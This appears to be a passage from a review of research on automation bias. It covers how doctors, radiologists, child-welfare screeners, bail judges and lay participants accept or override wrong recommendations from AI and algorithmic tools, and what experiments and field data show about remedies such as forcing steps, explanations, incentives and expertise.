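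A reviewer who suspects a recommendation is wrong may have no better answer, and should then withhold judgement and order a test or ask a colleague. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this response in five experiments. In these, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also see the answers of a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The experimenters had chosen questions that the model would get wrong, and its answers were nearly always wrong.

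In some groups, participants earned $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost by declining:

| Experiment | How the advice appeared | Payment for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, live | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | On request, recorded | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | On request, recorded | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
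| 2 | On request, recorded | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | On request, recorded | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | On request, recorded | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | Automatically, recorded | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Automatically, recorded | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to the AI answered nearly every question and got far less right. They gave fewer right answers in total than people without it, so some must have dropped, or never tried to reach, an answer they could have found alone. In the second experiment, average confidence without payment was 75.9 out of 100 for people with AI and 29.6 for people without it. An employer who sent only the low-confidence cases for a second opinion would miss most errors of this kind. Among Rosbach's pathologists, those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, but those who had felt more confident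 when working alone relied on it less.

Participants whose past experience with AI had been good had some reason to defer to it, even though the experimenters knew the tool was unreliable on these questions. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that following the advice cannot count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool because the advice was usually wrong. The participants' level of confidence is harder to defend, given how obscure the questions were. The experiments also don't show whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right, and findings from film trivia may not apply to diagnosis. Some newer models answered most of these questions correctly, though all three that the researchers tried failed on the hardest.

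### Warnings, prompts and a second person

The easiest remedy is to tell people to check. Skitka tested this in a second experiment with 144 students on the same flight task, again with six unannounced events and six wrong directives. Skitka told some students that they could verify the aid's directives and others that they must. A third group also heard an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared beside every directive. Some students worked alone, and others had a co-pilot who shared responsibility for monitoring while doing multiplication problems.

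None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Explaining the two errors reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 among students told only that they could verify. Students who had to verify made 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. The on-screen prompt and the co-pilot made no difference to either kind of error.

The pattern makes sense because a wrong directive gives people an occasion to remember the warning, and a missing alert does not. Even after the explanation, students followed 43% of the wrong directives. Skitka counted only errors on events the aid got wrong, so it is unclear whether the explanation also made students reject more of its correct directives. The co-pilot's failure is discouraging for workplaces that rely on a second signature, but the co-pilot's job was to share the monitoring, and someone assigned to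 disagree might behave differently.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A forcing step makes people think for themselves before they can accept a recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with 199 online participants, who chose which ingredient of a meal to replace in order to cut its carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right in three-quarters of cases. Participants had to make their own choice first, wait before the advice appeared, or click to see it, depending on their group. People with a forcing step accepted less wrong advice than people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an employer who lets users choose the interface would probably end up without an effective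 forcing step.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice should counter anchoring. It should also reduce omission errors in tasks such as reading X-rays, because the reader has to search the whole image before seeing the AI's findings. Buçinca's task did not test the effect on omission errors, because the AI always offered advice. People probably have to decide just before they see the advice, since an unaided reading in an earlier session did not protect Bernstein's radiologists.

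But people who answer first also stick to their own wrong answers, which may be why answering first lowered accuracy in the experiment by Tejeda and colleagues. A forcing step therefore reduces commission errors, where people accept wrong recommendations, but can cause enough needless overrides to cancel the gain. The result depends on how good the machine is compared with the person.

Making people ask for advice seems to be the weakest version. In Marcoccia's third experiment, unpaid participants had to request each answer from the AI, and they did so for an average of 5.27 of the six questions. In the fourth, the answers appeared automatically. Participants rarely declined to answer in either experiment (2% and 1%). The comparison is loose because the experiments were separate, but having to click for an answer evidently does little to deter people.

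### Explanations that make checking cheap

Explaining a recommendation does not reliably help people notice when it is wrong, though designers often hope it will. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* argues that in radiology, an explanation in ordinary language can help a physician understand and verify the rationale behind a suggested diagnosis. But in the experiments on explanations described earlier, people mostly accepted more right advice without getting better at rejecting wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, similarly reports that visual and textual explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes raise trust in wrong recommendations.

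Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) offered a way to reconcile the hope with these results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argued that people weigh the downsides of engaging with a task against the downsides of relying on the AI. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced the acceptance of wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to verify. They helped little or not at all when the maze was easy to solve anyway or the explanation took a lot of work to follow. In the inequality above, a useful explanation lowers *c*, while one that only sounds convincing leaves *c* unchanged and raises the person's estimate of *a*, which makes checking seem less worthwhile.

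Explanations that make an answer easy to check need not increase needless overrides. They help people confirm right answers as well as catch wrong ones, so d′ rises. But few professional tasks are as easy to check as a maze, where anyone can see whether a path runs through a wall. *Augmentation or erosion?* draws this contrast within medicine. When a colonoscopy system marks a spot on the screen, the doctor can check it by looking there, but checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one alone. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians with ordinary reference sources scored a median of 74% on complex written cases without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the physicians gained so little, but they may have been unable to tell when the model was right and dismissed some of its better suggestions. If so, a general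 warning against trusting AI would make these needless overrides more common.

The explanation also has to be true to the evidence. Many methods compute an approximate explanation after the machine has produced its answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that small changes in the input can alter such an explanation, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same answer. People who check one of these explanations therefore still need to check the case. An explanation that points to a region of the image or a passage in the file is safer, because the person can inspect that evidence directly. But it directs people only to what the machine has detected, so it does little to prevent omission errors.

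A confidence signal is a simpler aid to checking. Lahore University of Management Sciences, the university behind Qazi's trial, has registered a follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which combines the model's baseline accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Such a signal can help people choose what to check only if it tends to be lower when the model is wrong. If it is high for wrong answers, it will steer physicians away from the cases that most need their attention.

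### Accountability and pay

Raising *L*, the loss from an accepted error, should also make people check more. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students were less likely to rely uncritically on the flight-task aid when experimenters held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But when Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Professional pilots may already feel more responsible than students earning course credit, so an experimenter's instruction may add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, did check the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. However, Mosier and colleagues found this link in a post hoc analysis, and conscientiousness may explain it if conscientious pilots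 both feel more accountable and check more.

Paying people for accuracy had a clearer effect in Marcoccia's experiments. Paid participants requested the AI's answers for 4.93 questions instead of 5.44 in the second experiment, and for 4.53 instead of 5.27 in the third. Among people with AI, payment raised the share of right answers by five to seven percentage points in each of the three experiments that tested it. In the third and fourth, payment did not improve accuracy among people without AI, so it seems to have worked by weakening reliance on the advice rather than by making people try harder in general. Some people may also have looked up answers elsewhere, which the researchers did not record.

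Payment restored little of the willingness to say "I don't know". Among people with AI, it had no clear effect on the rate of such answers in the second experiment and raised it by about six percentage points in the third and fourth, to 8% and 7%. At the average rates in the table, people with AI lost 36 to 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 to 8 cents for people without it. Anyone could have avoided the loss by saying "I don't know" every time. Larger stakes might do more. Marcoccia and colleagues also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) in which people who consulted an AI that gave wrong answers became less accurate and more confident, and incentives did not eliminate the effect.

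The AI in Marcoccia's experiments was almost never right, so they provide no evidence about how often people reject correct advice. Someone who rejected its advice at random would have improved as much as someone who spotted its errors. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the same payment might lead people to check its advice better or just make them more suspicious.

Accountability also affects whether people accept wrong recommendations. Participants in these experiments were paid according to whether the answer was right, regardless of who or what supplied it. Requiring a written report only after overrides, as in the example from Sterz and colleagues, instead encourages commission errors. Legal liability can push doctors either way, since they may be blamed for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. *Augmentation or erosion?* endorses a rule that clinicians record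 a reason for accepting or rejecting each recommendation, beyond the fact that the system made it. Following the rule takes time on every case, and busy clinicians may come to write their reasons as mechanically as Bainbridge's operators filled in their logs.

### Meeting the aid's failures in training

People who know that a machine makes mistakes may still not expect one in the case before them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested whether people guard against errors better after experiencing them than after only being warned. Twenty-four participants learned to run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. All knew that the aid could be wrong, but only some saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked more of the relevant readings before acting on a diagnosis, though still fewer than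 they needed to. When the aid later gave a false diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least.

The training clearly improved checking, but the experiment had too few participants to show much about how many commission errors this prevented. Better checking should not by itself produce needless overrides, because a person who compares a right diagnosis with accurate readings will find that it is right and lose only the time spent checking. Training that only lowered people's opinion of the aid would be less useful, because Skitka's students already underrated their aid and still made commission errors.

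The errors people are exposed to in training probably have to resemble the failures they will face. Seeing wrong diagnoses teaches them to question a diagnosis, which addresses commission errors, but it seems unlikely to make them search for faults the aid misses. They also have to find out that the aid was wrong. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people's confidence stayed high even after the AI had erred. Many workplaces give feedback late or never, so a radiologist may not learn for years that the software missed a cancer. Reliance drills, which use deliberately altered output, could supply that feedback if the organisers tell people afterwards what they missed.

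Bahner's participants could test a diagnosis by reading a few values from a screen. Qazi's physicians had no comparable check, so once they doubted a suggested diagnosis, they had to work out from the patient's history whether another one fitted better, which takes medical skill as well as wariness.

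## Do more skilled people catch more machine errors?

Medical skill ought to help a physician reject a wrong diagnosis, but researchers measure skill in different ways. Many use years of experience, which are easy to count. Others measure unaided performance, which can vary widely among people with the same number of years. A person may also catch an error through independent information, meaning relevant information the machine never had. For example, a junior doctor who has just heard from a patient's daughter that the patient stopped taking his tablets can correct a recommendation that a professor with only the chart would have accepted.

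Good unaided performance does not guarantee that a person catches errors. Let *s* be the share of cases a person gets right alone and *a* the share the machine gets right. Let *g* be the share of the machine's right answers that the person would also have reached alone, and *c* the share of its errors for which the person would have had the right answer. Then

$$s = a\,g + (1-a)\,c.$$

If a machine is right 90% of the time and two people are each right 80% of the time, one person could have the right answer for none of the machine's errors and the other for all of them. Both would get the same score on an ordinary test of unaided performance. The share of the machine's correct answers that the person also gets right, *g*, would be about 0.89 for the first person and 0.78 for the second. Independent information directly raises *c*, the share of the machine's errors for which a person has the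 right answer, when it covers what the machine lacked.

To catch a machine's error, people have to be able to reach the right answer themselves and then use it. Bernstein's radiologists detected about 97% of a set of cancers unaided, but missed up to a third of them when they saw that the experimenters had labelled them "Normal".

### Radiologists facing wrong suggestions

The clearest evidence that experience helps comes from the mammogram experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. After the ten trust-building cases, they read 40 more, and the supposed AI suggested the wrong category for 12 of these. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published averages:

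| Experience | Readers | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong | Overall accuracy | Minimum d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 0.8 |

The most experienced readers lost the least accuracy when the suggestion was wrong, but they still lost nearly 37 percentage points. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that they averaged more than 15 years of experience and quotes Dratsch as surprised that wrong suggestions misled even them. Inexperienced readers were the most inclined to follow suggestions that were too high, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very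 experienced.

The very experienced radiologists rejected more of the wrong suggestions but slightly fewer of the right ones, so their d′ was higher. General suspicion would not produce this pattern. The figures in the table are minimums, because a reader who rejected a wrong category but chose another wrong one counts as fooled.

The very experienced group was also the only one to beat the supposed AI, scoring about one percentage point above its 70% accuracy on the 40 cases. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same readers would have scored about 79%, much worse than the AI alone.

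Only five readers were very experienced, but the gap between them and the inexperienced readers is too wide to be due to chance alone. Based on the published spread, the 95% interval for accuracy on wrong suggestions is about 34% to 57% for the very experienced and about 10% to 29% for the inexperienced. A more serious limitation is that nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. The very experienced readers may have resisted the wrong categories because they were better at reading those images, or because long practice had taught them to form a view before looking at anyone else's, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

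A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested nine readers on 20 scans of brain arteries, with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a dangerous bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers who saw the false mark rated these scans unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 without AI. Moderately experienced readers dropped from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

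The two groups were similarly accurate on these scans without the AI, so something that unaided accuracy did not measure seems to explain why they responded to it differently. Perhaps the experienced readers were more confident in their ratings, or knew the harmless variants by name. But each group's 30 readings came from about three people, and a different three might have behaved differently. The false marks also tested only commission errors. An experienced reader who can dismiss a mark as harmless may be no better than a novice at catching what the software fails to mark.

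*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammogram reading, did not find the same advantage. Average error did not differ significantly with experience of mammography or of AI. A pilot may be too small to detect a moderate difference, so this is weak evidence against an effect of experience.

### Who gains and who loses

A machine's help could also hurt skilled readers more than less skilled ones. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed a trial in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms twice, once alone and once with software that marked suspicious areas. The software dates from the late 1990s, so its accuracy has little bearing on current systems, but the trial is still useful because every reader read every case both ways.

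Povyakalo and colleagues measured each reader's skill when working alone as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of normal cases recalled. A perfect reader would score 1 and someone guessing would score 0. The 50 professionals scored between 0.37 and 0.76. With the software's marks, the 44 weaker readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers. The six strongest recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder cancers, which at least half of all readers had missed when working alone.

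The most likely mechanism is omission error. The software correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the harder ones. A strong reader who would have spotted a faint cancer without the software may have dismissed it because the software had not marked it, whereas a weaker reader would have missed it anyway. However, Povyakalo and colleagues found no statistically significant effect when they looked separately at the cancers that the software had missed.

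There are reasons to doubt the result. It amounts to about 13 readings out of 89. Povyakalo and colleagues called their analysis exploratory, and they drew the line between strong and weak readers after seeing the pattern in the data. The original trial had concluded that the software did not affect able and less able readers differently.

Regression to the mean could also explain much of the drop. The six top scorers on a test are partly lucky, and luck doesn't carry over to the next test. Working alone, the six had recalled 40% of the harder cancers, compared with about 31% for all readers. If that whole gap was luck, their recall would have fallen by nearly ten percentage points on a second reading even without the software. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this unlikely because readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with the share of cancers they recalled. But the p-value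 was 0.08, so the result is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, showed how regression to the mean can mislead. They had data on 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates. They measured error as the distance from the true probability, in points out of 100. When they calculated radiologists' unaided error and their improvement from the same cases, weaker radiologists seemed to gain more, by about 0.36 points for each extra point of unaided error. When they used separate cases for the two calculations, the link was no longer statistically significant.

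Experience was no better at predicting who would benefit from AI. Yu and colleagues based their predictions on years of practice, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools. The radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points on average, and those predicted to gain less improved by 0.09. Yet after a correction for measurement noise, the half who benefited most improved by an average of 0.47 points, while the other half got worse by 0.36. None of the characteristics in the survey accounted for this difference.

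Skill still matters when radiologists use AI. If AI reduces everyone's error by about the same amount, radiologists who are better alone will also be better with AI, and Yu and colleagues found that they were. When they sorted the readings into five groups by the radiologist's unaided error, average error with AI ranged from 8.0 points in the best group to 14.9 in the worst. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis, also found that junior readers with AI did worse than senior readers with AI after adjusting for the type of scan, though seniority was not a significant predictor on its own.

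A hospital deciding who should get the software should look at how much people improve with it. To choose who makes the final decision, it should look at accuracy with the software in use, since the best person to make that decision can be someone who gains nothing from the AI.

Neither measure shows who catches the machine's errors, because both average over right and wrong advice. The radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points when the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the truth, but rose by 16.8 points in the few hundred readings where it was more than 80 points off. Yu and colleagues concluded that radiologists struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. These averages cover all the radiologists, so they don't show whether the better ones resisted bad advice more.

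The same data could show whether independent information helps radiologists correct the AI, because the radiologists had the patient's clinical history for half of the readings. But Yu and colleagues pooled the readings with and without a history, so their analysis does not test this.

### Being better or worse than the machine

A person's skill relative to the machine's may matter most. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The paper reports each result as Hedges' g, a difference between two averages measured in standard deviations.

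People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but, on average, worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine. They illustrate this with an experiment that kept the interface, the participant pool and the AI's 73% accuracy the same across different tasks. On bird pictures, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, below the AI's own 73%. To reach 90% on the bird pictures, participants must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors.

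That explanation is plausible, but a person who judges advice equally well on both tasks could produce a similar split. Suppose that each task has two possible answers, that the person and the AI make their mistakes independently, and that the person switches to the AI's answer in 60% of disagreements where the AI is right and 20% of those where it is wrong:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together, measured | Together, if people judged advice equally well on both |
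|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 85% |
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 72% |

The last column has a gain on birds and a small loss on reviews, even though the person judges advice equally well on both. This is because sticking to one's own answer sacrifices less accuracy when that answer is usually right. The measured results are further apart than this simple model predicts, so people probably did judge the advice better on birds, as Vaccaro and colleagues suppose. But the pattern across 106 experiments does not by itself prove that skilled people are better at spotting errors.

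The pattern also comes mostly from comparisons between tasks. People are better at recognising birds than fake reviews, but an AI's mistakes about birds may also be more obvious. The type of participant, from crowd workers to doctors, made no significant difference to the results. Skill may still matter, because doctors were not necessarily more skilled relative to the AI they worked with than crowd workers were relative to theirs. But the result suggests that hiring professionals is not enough to make a human-AI combination work.

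Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and summarise the studies. They included 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The researchers checked the agents' work themselves, and those checks were small, but the averages are close to those from 2024.

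The results are less stable when split by whether the person or the AI was better. In the newer data, people with AI beat people alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where the person was. When the person is stronger, beating the person alone also means beating the AI alone, so the clear gain for stronger people in 2024 does not seem to have reappeared, at least not at a similar size. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. The change could be because people find errors in fluent text harder to spot, or because the newer experiments covered different tasks. Either way, it weakens the case for relying on a person who is better than the machine to improve its output.

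### Checking a machine that knows more

Many reviewers will be checking machines that outperform them. The best-known example in medicine is the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 alone scored 92%, compared with 76% for physicians using it and 74% for physicians using only ordinary sources. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the adjusted difference between the two groups of physicians was 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8. The trial therefore rules out a large average benefit from giving physicians GPT-4, but not a modest one. The model's lead over physicians using ordinary sources was also uncertain, at 16 points with an interval from 2 to 30.

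Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have written poor prompts, clung to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. These explanations are untested, and they have different implications for skill. Medical knowledge does little to help someone who cannot get a good answer from the model, and it may make a first idea harder to give up.

A short calculation shows why a skilled person can have difficulty checking a better machine. Take a task with two possible answers and a person and a machine whose mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the machine is

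$$P(\text{machine right} \mid \text{disagree}) = \frac{a(1-s)}{a(1-s) + (1-a)s}.$$

With *a* = 0.92 and *s* = 0.74, the machine is right in 80% of disagreements. Raising the person's accuracy to 84%, the upper-quartile score among physicians without GPT-4, lowers the machine's share only to 69%. These figures are only an illustration, because Goh's scores were marks on a rubric for reasoning, not shares of right answers. Until *s* exceeds *a*, a person who always sides with their own answer makes more needless overrides than correct ones and fails the break-even condition.

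More skill still helps, because more skilled people reach the right answer more often and are more likely to be right when they disagree with the machine. But they also need a way to tell which disagreements they are right about, such as knowledge of the machine's typical failures, a quick way to verify a particular claim, or independent information. Child-welfare screeners and judges often have information that a risk score leaves out, and researchers can study records of their decisions to see how well they use it.

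Experts may not recognise when a machine is more likely to be right than they are. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that national-security professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did. Because the advice was good, discounting it made the professionals less accurate. Their experience seems to have made them less willing to accept advice without making them better at judging it.

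Studies in medicine found the same reluctance, but not the same harm. In a test by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists with more experience relied less on the AI. They also cite a 2005 study by Dreiseitl and Binder, in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis when software disagreed. The theory of "technology dominance", which Rosbach and colleagues trace to Arnold and colleagues in 1998, predicts that people with little experience of a task will rely on a system too much.

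Relying less on a machine helps experts when its advice is bad but hurts them when it is good, so an intelligence agency could wrongly take its senior analysts' more frequent overrides as a sign of expertise. Dratsch's results are more encouraging because the very experienced radiologists accepted correct suggestions at least as often as their juniors did. This might be because they could look at the evidence for each case, while Logg's professional forecasters had to judge events that had not happened yet. The forecasters may also have practiced for years without quick feedback on whether they were right, which would build confidence faster than skill.

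Tests of wrong advice from language models do not yet show whether skill protects people from being misled. Qazi's trial showed that bad advice can mislead trained physicians, but not whether it misled better diagnosticians less. Newer models have also replaced the ones used in Goh's and Qazi's trials, GPT-4 and ChatGPT-4o. If the newer models make fewer and subtler errors, physicians will need more skill to improve on them than physicians needed in either trial.

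### The missing experiment

On current evidence, how well people perform alone is a good predictor of how accurate they will be with a machine's help. Long experience probably helps people somewhat to resist wrong suggestions, at least when they can inspect the evidence. Neither unaided performance nor experience reliably predicts how much people will gain from the machine, or whether their overrides will improve on a machine that is much better than they are.

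These results are also only correlations. Radiologists with 15 years of experience differ from beginners in age, training, confidence and status, and poor readers may have left the profession before then. In Vaccaro's comparisons, the task and the machine's errors change along with people's relative skill. The case for keeping analytic skills depends on whether practice makes the same person catch more errors, and none of the experiments above varied a person's skill while holding the task and the advice fixed.

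Such an experiment would start with people of similar ability and randomly assign some of them to regular unaided practice. Everyone should spend the same amount of time with the machine, because people who used it more would also learn more about how it behaves, and the experimenters could not separate that knowledge from skill at the task. After some weeks or months, all participants would take an unaided test and then judge a new set of cases. They would all see the same recommendations, some of them wrong. Using different cases for the test and the final judgements would avoid the false correlation that Yu and colleagues found.

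The experimenters should look for a higher d′ in the group that practised, not just more overrides. In half of the cases, they could also give everyone a relevant fact that the machine lacks, such as a patient's medical history. Practice might help people mainly by letting them see why such a fact matters. If so, the combined benefit of skill and independent information would be greater than the sum of their separate benefits.

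Researchers would also need to decide what counts as a caught error. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors in breast imaging, scored the category they gave each image separately from their treatment plan. A doctor can accept a wrong category and still order the right test, so an experiment that scored only the category would exaggerate the harm.

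The experiment would have to be larger than most in this field. It would need about 385 responses to wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 60%. Dratsch's very experienced group supplied 60. If each person saw 12 wrong recommendations, as Dratsch's radiologists did, each group would need at least 32 people, and probably more because one person's responses tend to be similar. Recruiting that many specialists for months of controlled practice would be expensive. Recruiting novices to learn a simple image-reading task would cost much less, but a few weeks of practice may not build the skill a radiologist has after 15 years.

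## What happens when professionals overrule machines at work?

Researchers know which recommendations are wrong in an experiment, but records of real decisions rarely contain that information because they show only what happened after the option chosen. Nobody learns whether a defendant whom a judge jailed until trial would have returned to court, or how long an applicant whom a manager rejected would have stayed in the job.

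The missing outcomes mostly hide needless detentions, because a judge may later hear about a wrongful release but sees nothing go wrong after detaining someone needlessly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a city where judges rejected 54% of an algorithm's recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release. The algorithm recommended release for about 84% of defendants, so slightly more than half of the overrides were towards detention, and court records could not show whether those were correct. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on how many of the detained defendants would have behaved badly if released.

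To narrow that range, researchers need a natural experiment, such as a software fault or a rota that happens to give different judges similar defendants.

### Call screeners with a faulty risk score

Workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect the county will investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that shows a score from 1 to 20. The tool uses administrative records to estimate how likely it is that the authorities will remove a child from home, or that someone will call about the child again. If the removal score reached 18, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, workers could decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

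For a time, a fault made some of the tool's database queries return zeros instead of the correct values, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. Creating such errors for an experiment would have been unethical. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made up to December 2017.

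Workers investigated 66% of all calls that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They were more likely to override a flag when it was mistaken, but they still followed most of the mistaken flags.

Workers seem to have been better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Among calls that deserved a mandatory flag, they investigated about the same share regardless of the displayed score, even when the fault had lowered the removal score by more than 12 points. Scores that were too high made a visible difference only in the top range, where workers investigated fewer of the calls that deserved a lower score.

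The workers had plenty of information that didn't come from the tool. They had heard the call or its contents, and they had time to open the county's records, which still held the correct history. The tool gave no reasons for its score, which may have helped. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing workers the inputs could have exposed the fault, but could also have persuaded them that they didn't need to open the original records.

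It is less clear that workers detected the errors. A screener who ignored the score and read the file would also investigate more calls with a high true score, since the true score summarises that file. Workers did not ignore the tool altogether. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have received a mandatory flag, and afterwards 71%. But if the flag had caused that rise, the investigation rate should have lagged for calls that wrongly lost their flag, and it did not. Perhaps the tool's introduction led workers to pay more attention to family history in general.

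The results also don't show that the overrides improved on the tool. If workers overrode about 30% of the correct flags, their d′ was only about 0.35. At those rates, their overrides would have brought decisions closer to the corrected flags only if more than 40% of flags were wrong, which is unlikely given how many scores were accurate. Matching the corrected flags is a harsh standard, because risk is only one reason to investigate. A worker might rightly decline to investigate a high-risk family that the county had just visited.

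The results of the investigations are some evidence that the workers chose sensibly. Among investigated families in the same 11 to 15 range, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The outcomes for families that the workers chose not to investigate are unknown.

### Bail judges and a risk algorithm that worked

Angelova and colleagues studied a setting where the human reviewer's task was harder because the algorithm had no known fault. They analysed 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The law required these judges to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk from a few facts, such as age and previous arrests, and recommended release or detention.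 Judges could override it for any reason.

Comparing misconduct rates directly would be unfair to lenient judges, who release riskier people. Angelova and colleagues instead compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For judge *j*, let $R_j$ be the share of defendants released and $M_j$ the share of those released who then committed misconduct. The measure is

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{\text{alg}}(R_j),$$

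where the second term is the misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. A positive value means that the judge did worse than the algorithm.

The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and their behavior on release could not be observed. But the court's rota assigned judges largely by chance among defendants arrested at about the same time, so the judges saw similar people. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their results approximate how that whole group would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the release rate for the group and extended the line to 100% release. They then repeated this for a range of risk scores.

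By this measure, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6 percentage points). On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random, but the standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be as low as about 40%.

If the judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have committed misconduct, compared with 15.9% of the people they did release. Taken literally, these figures mean that the people the judges detained posed less risk on average than those they released. But the gap is not much bigger than the standard error of the 14.7% estimate, so it is suggestive at best.

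The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent arrests, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. This makes it less likely that judges scored badly only because they cared mainly about violence while the main measure also counted missed court dates. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to have smaller racial disparities, so the others were not simply trading accuracy for fairness. The method does depend on extending a line beyond much of the data, so Angelova and colleagues also ran a check that extended it only as far as the most lenient judge. About 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm when the check assumed that all the remaining defendants would have committed misconduct, which is the assumption least favourable to the algorithm.

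### The judges who did better

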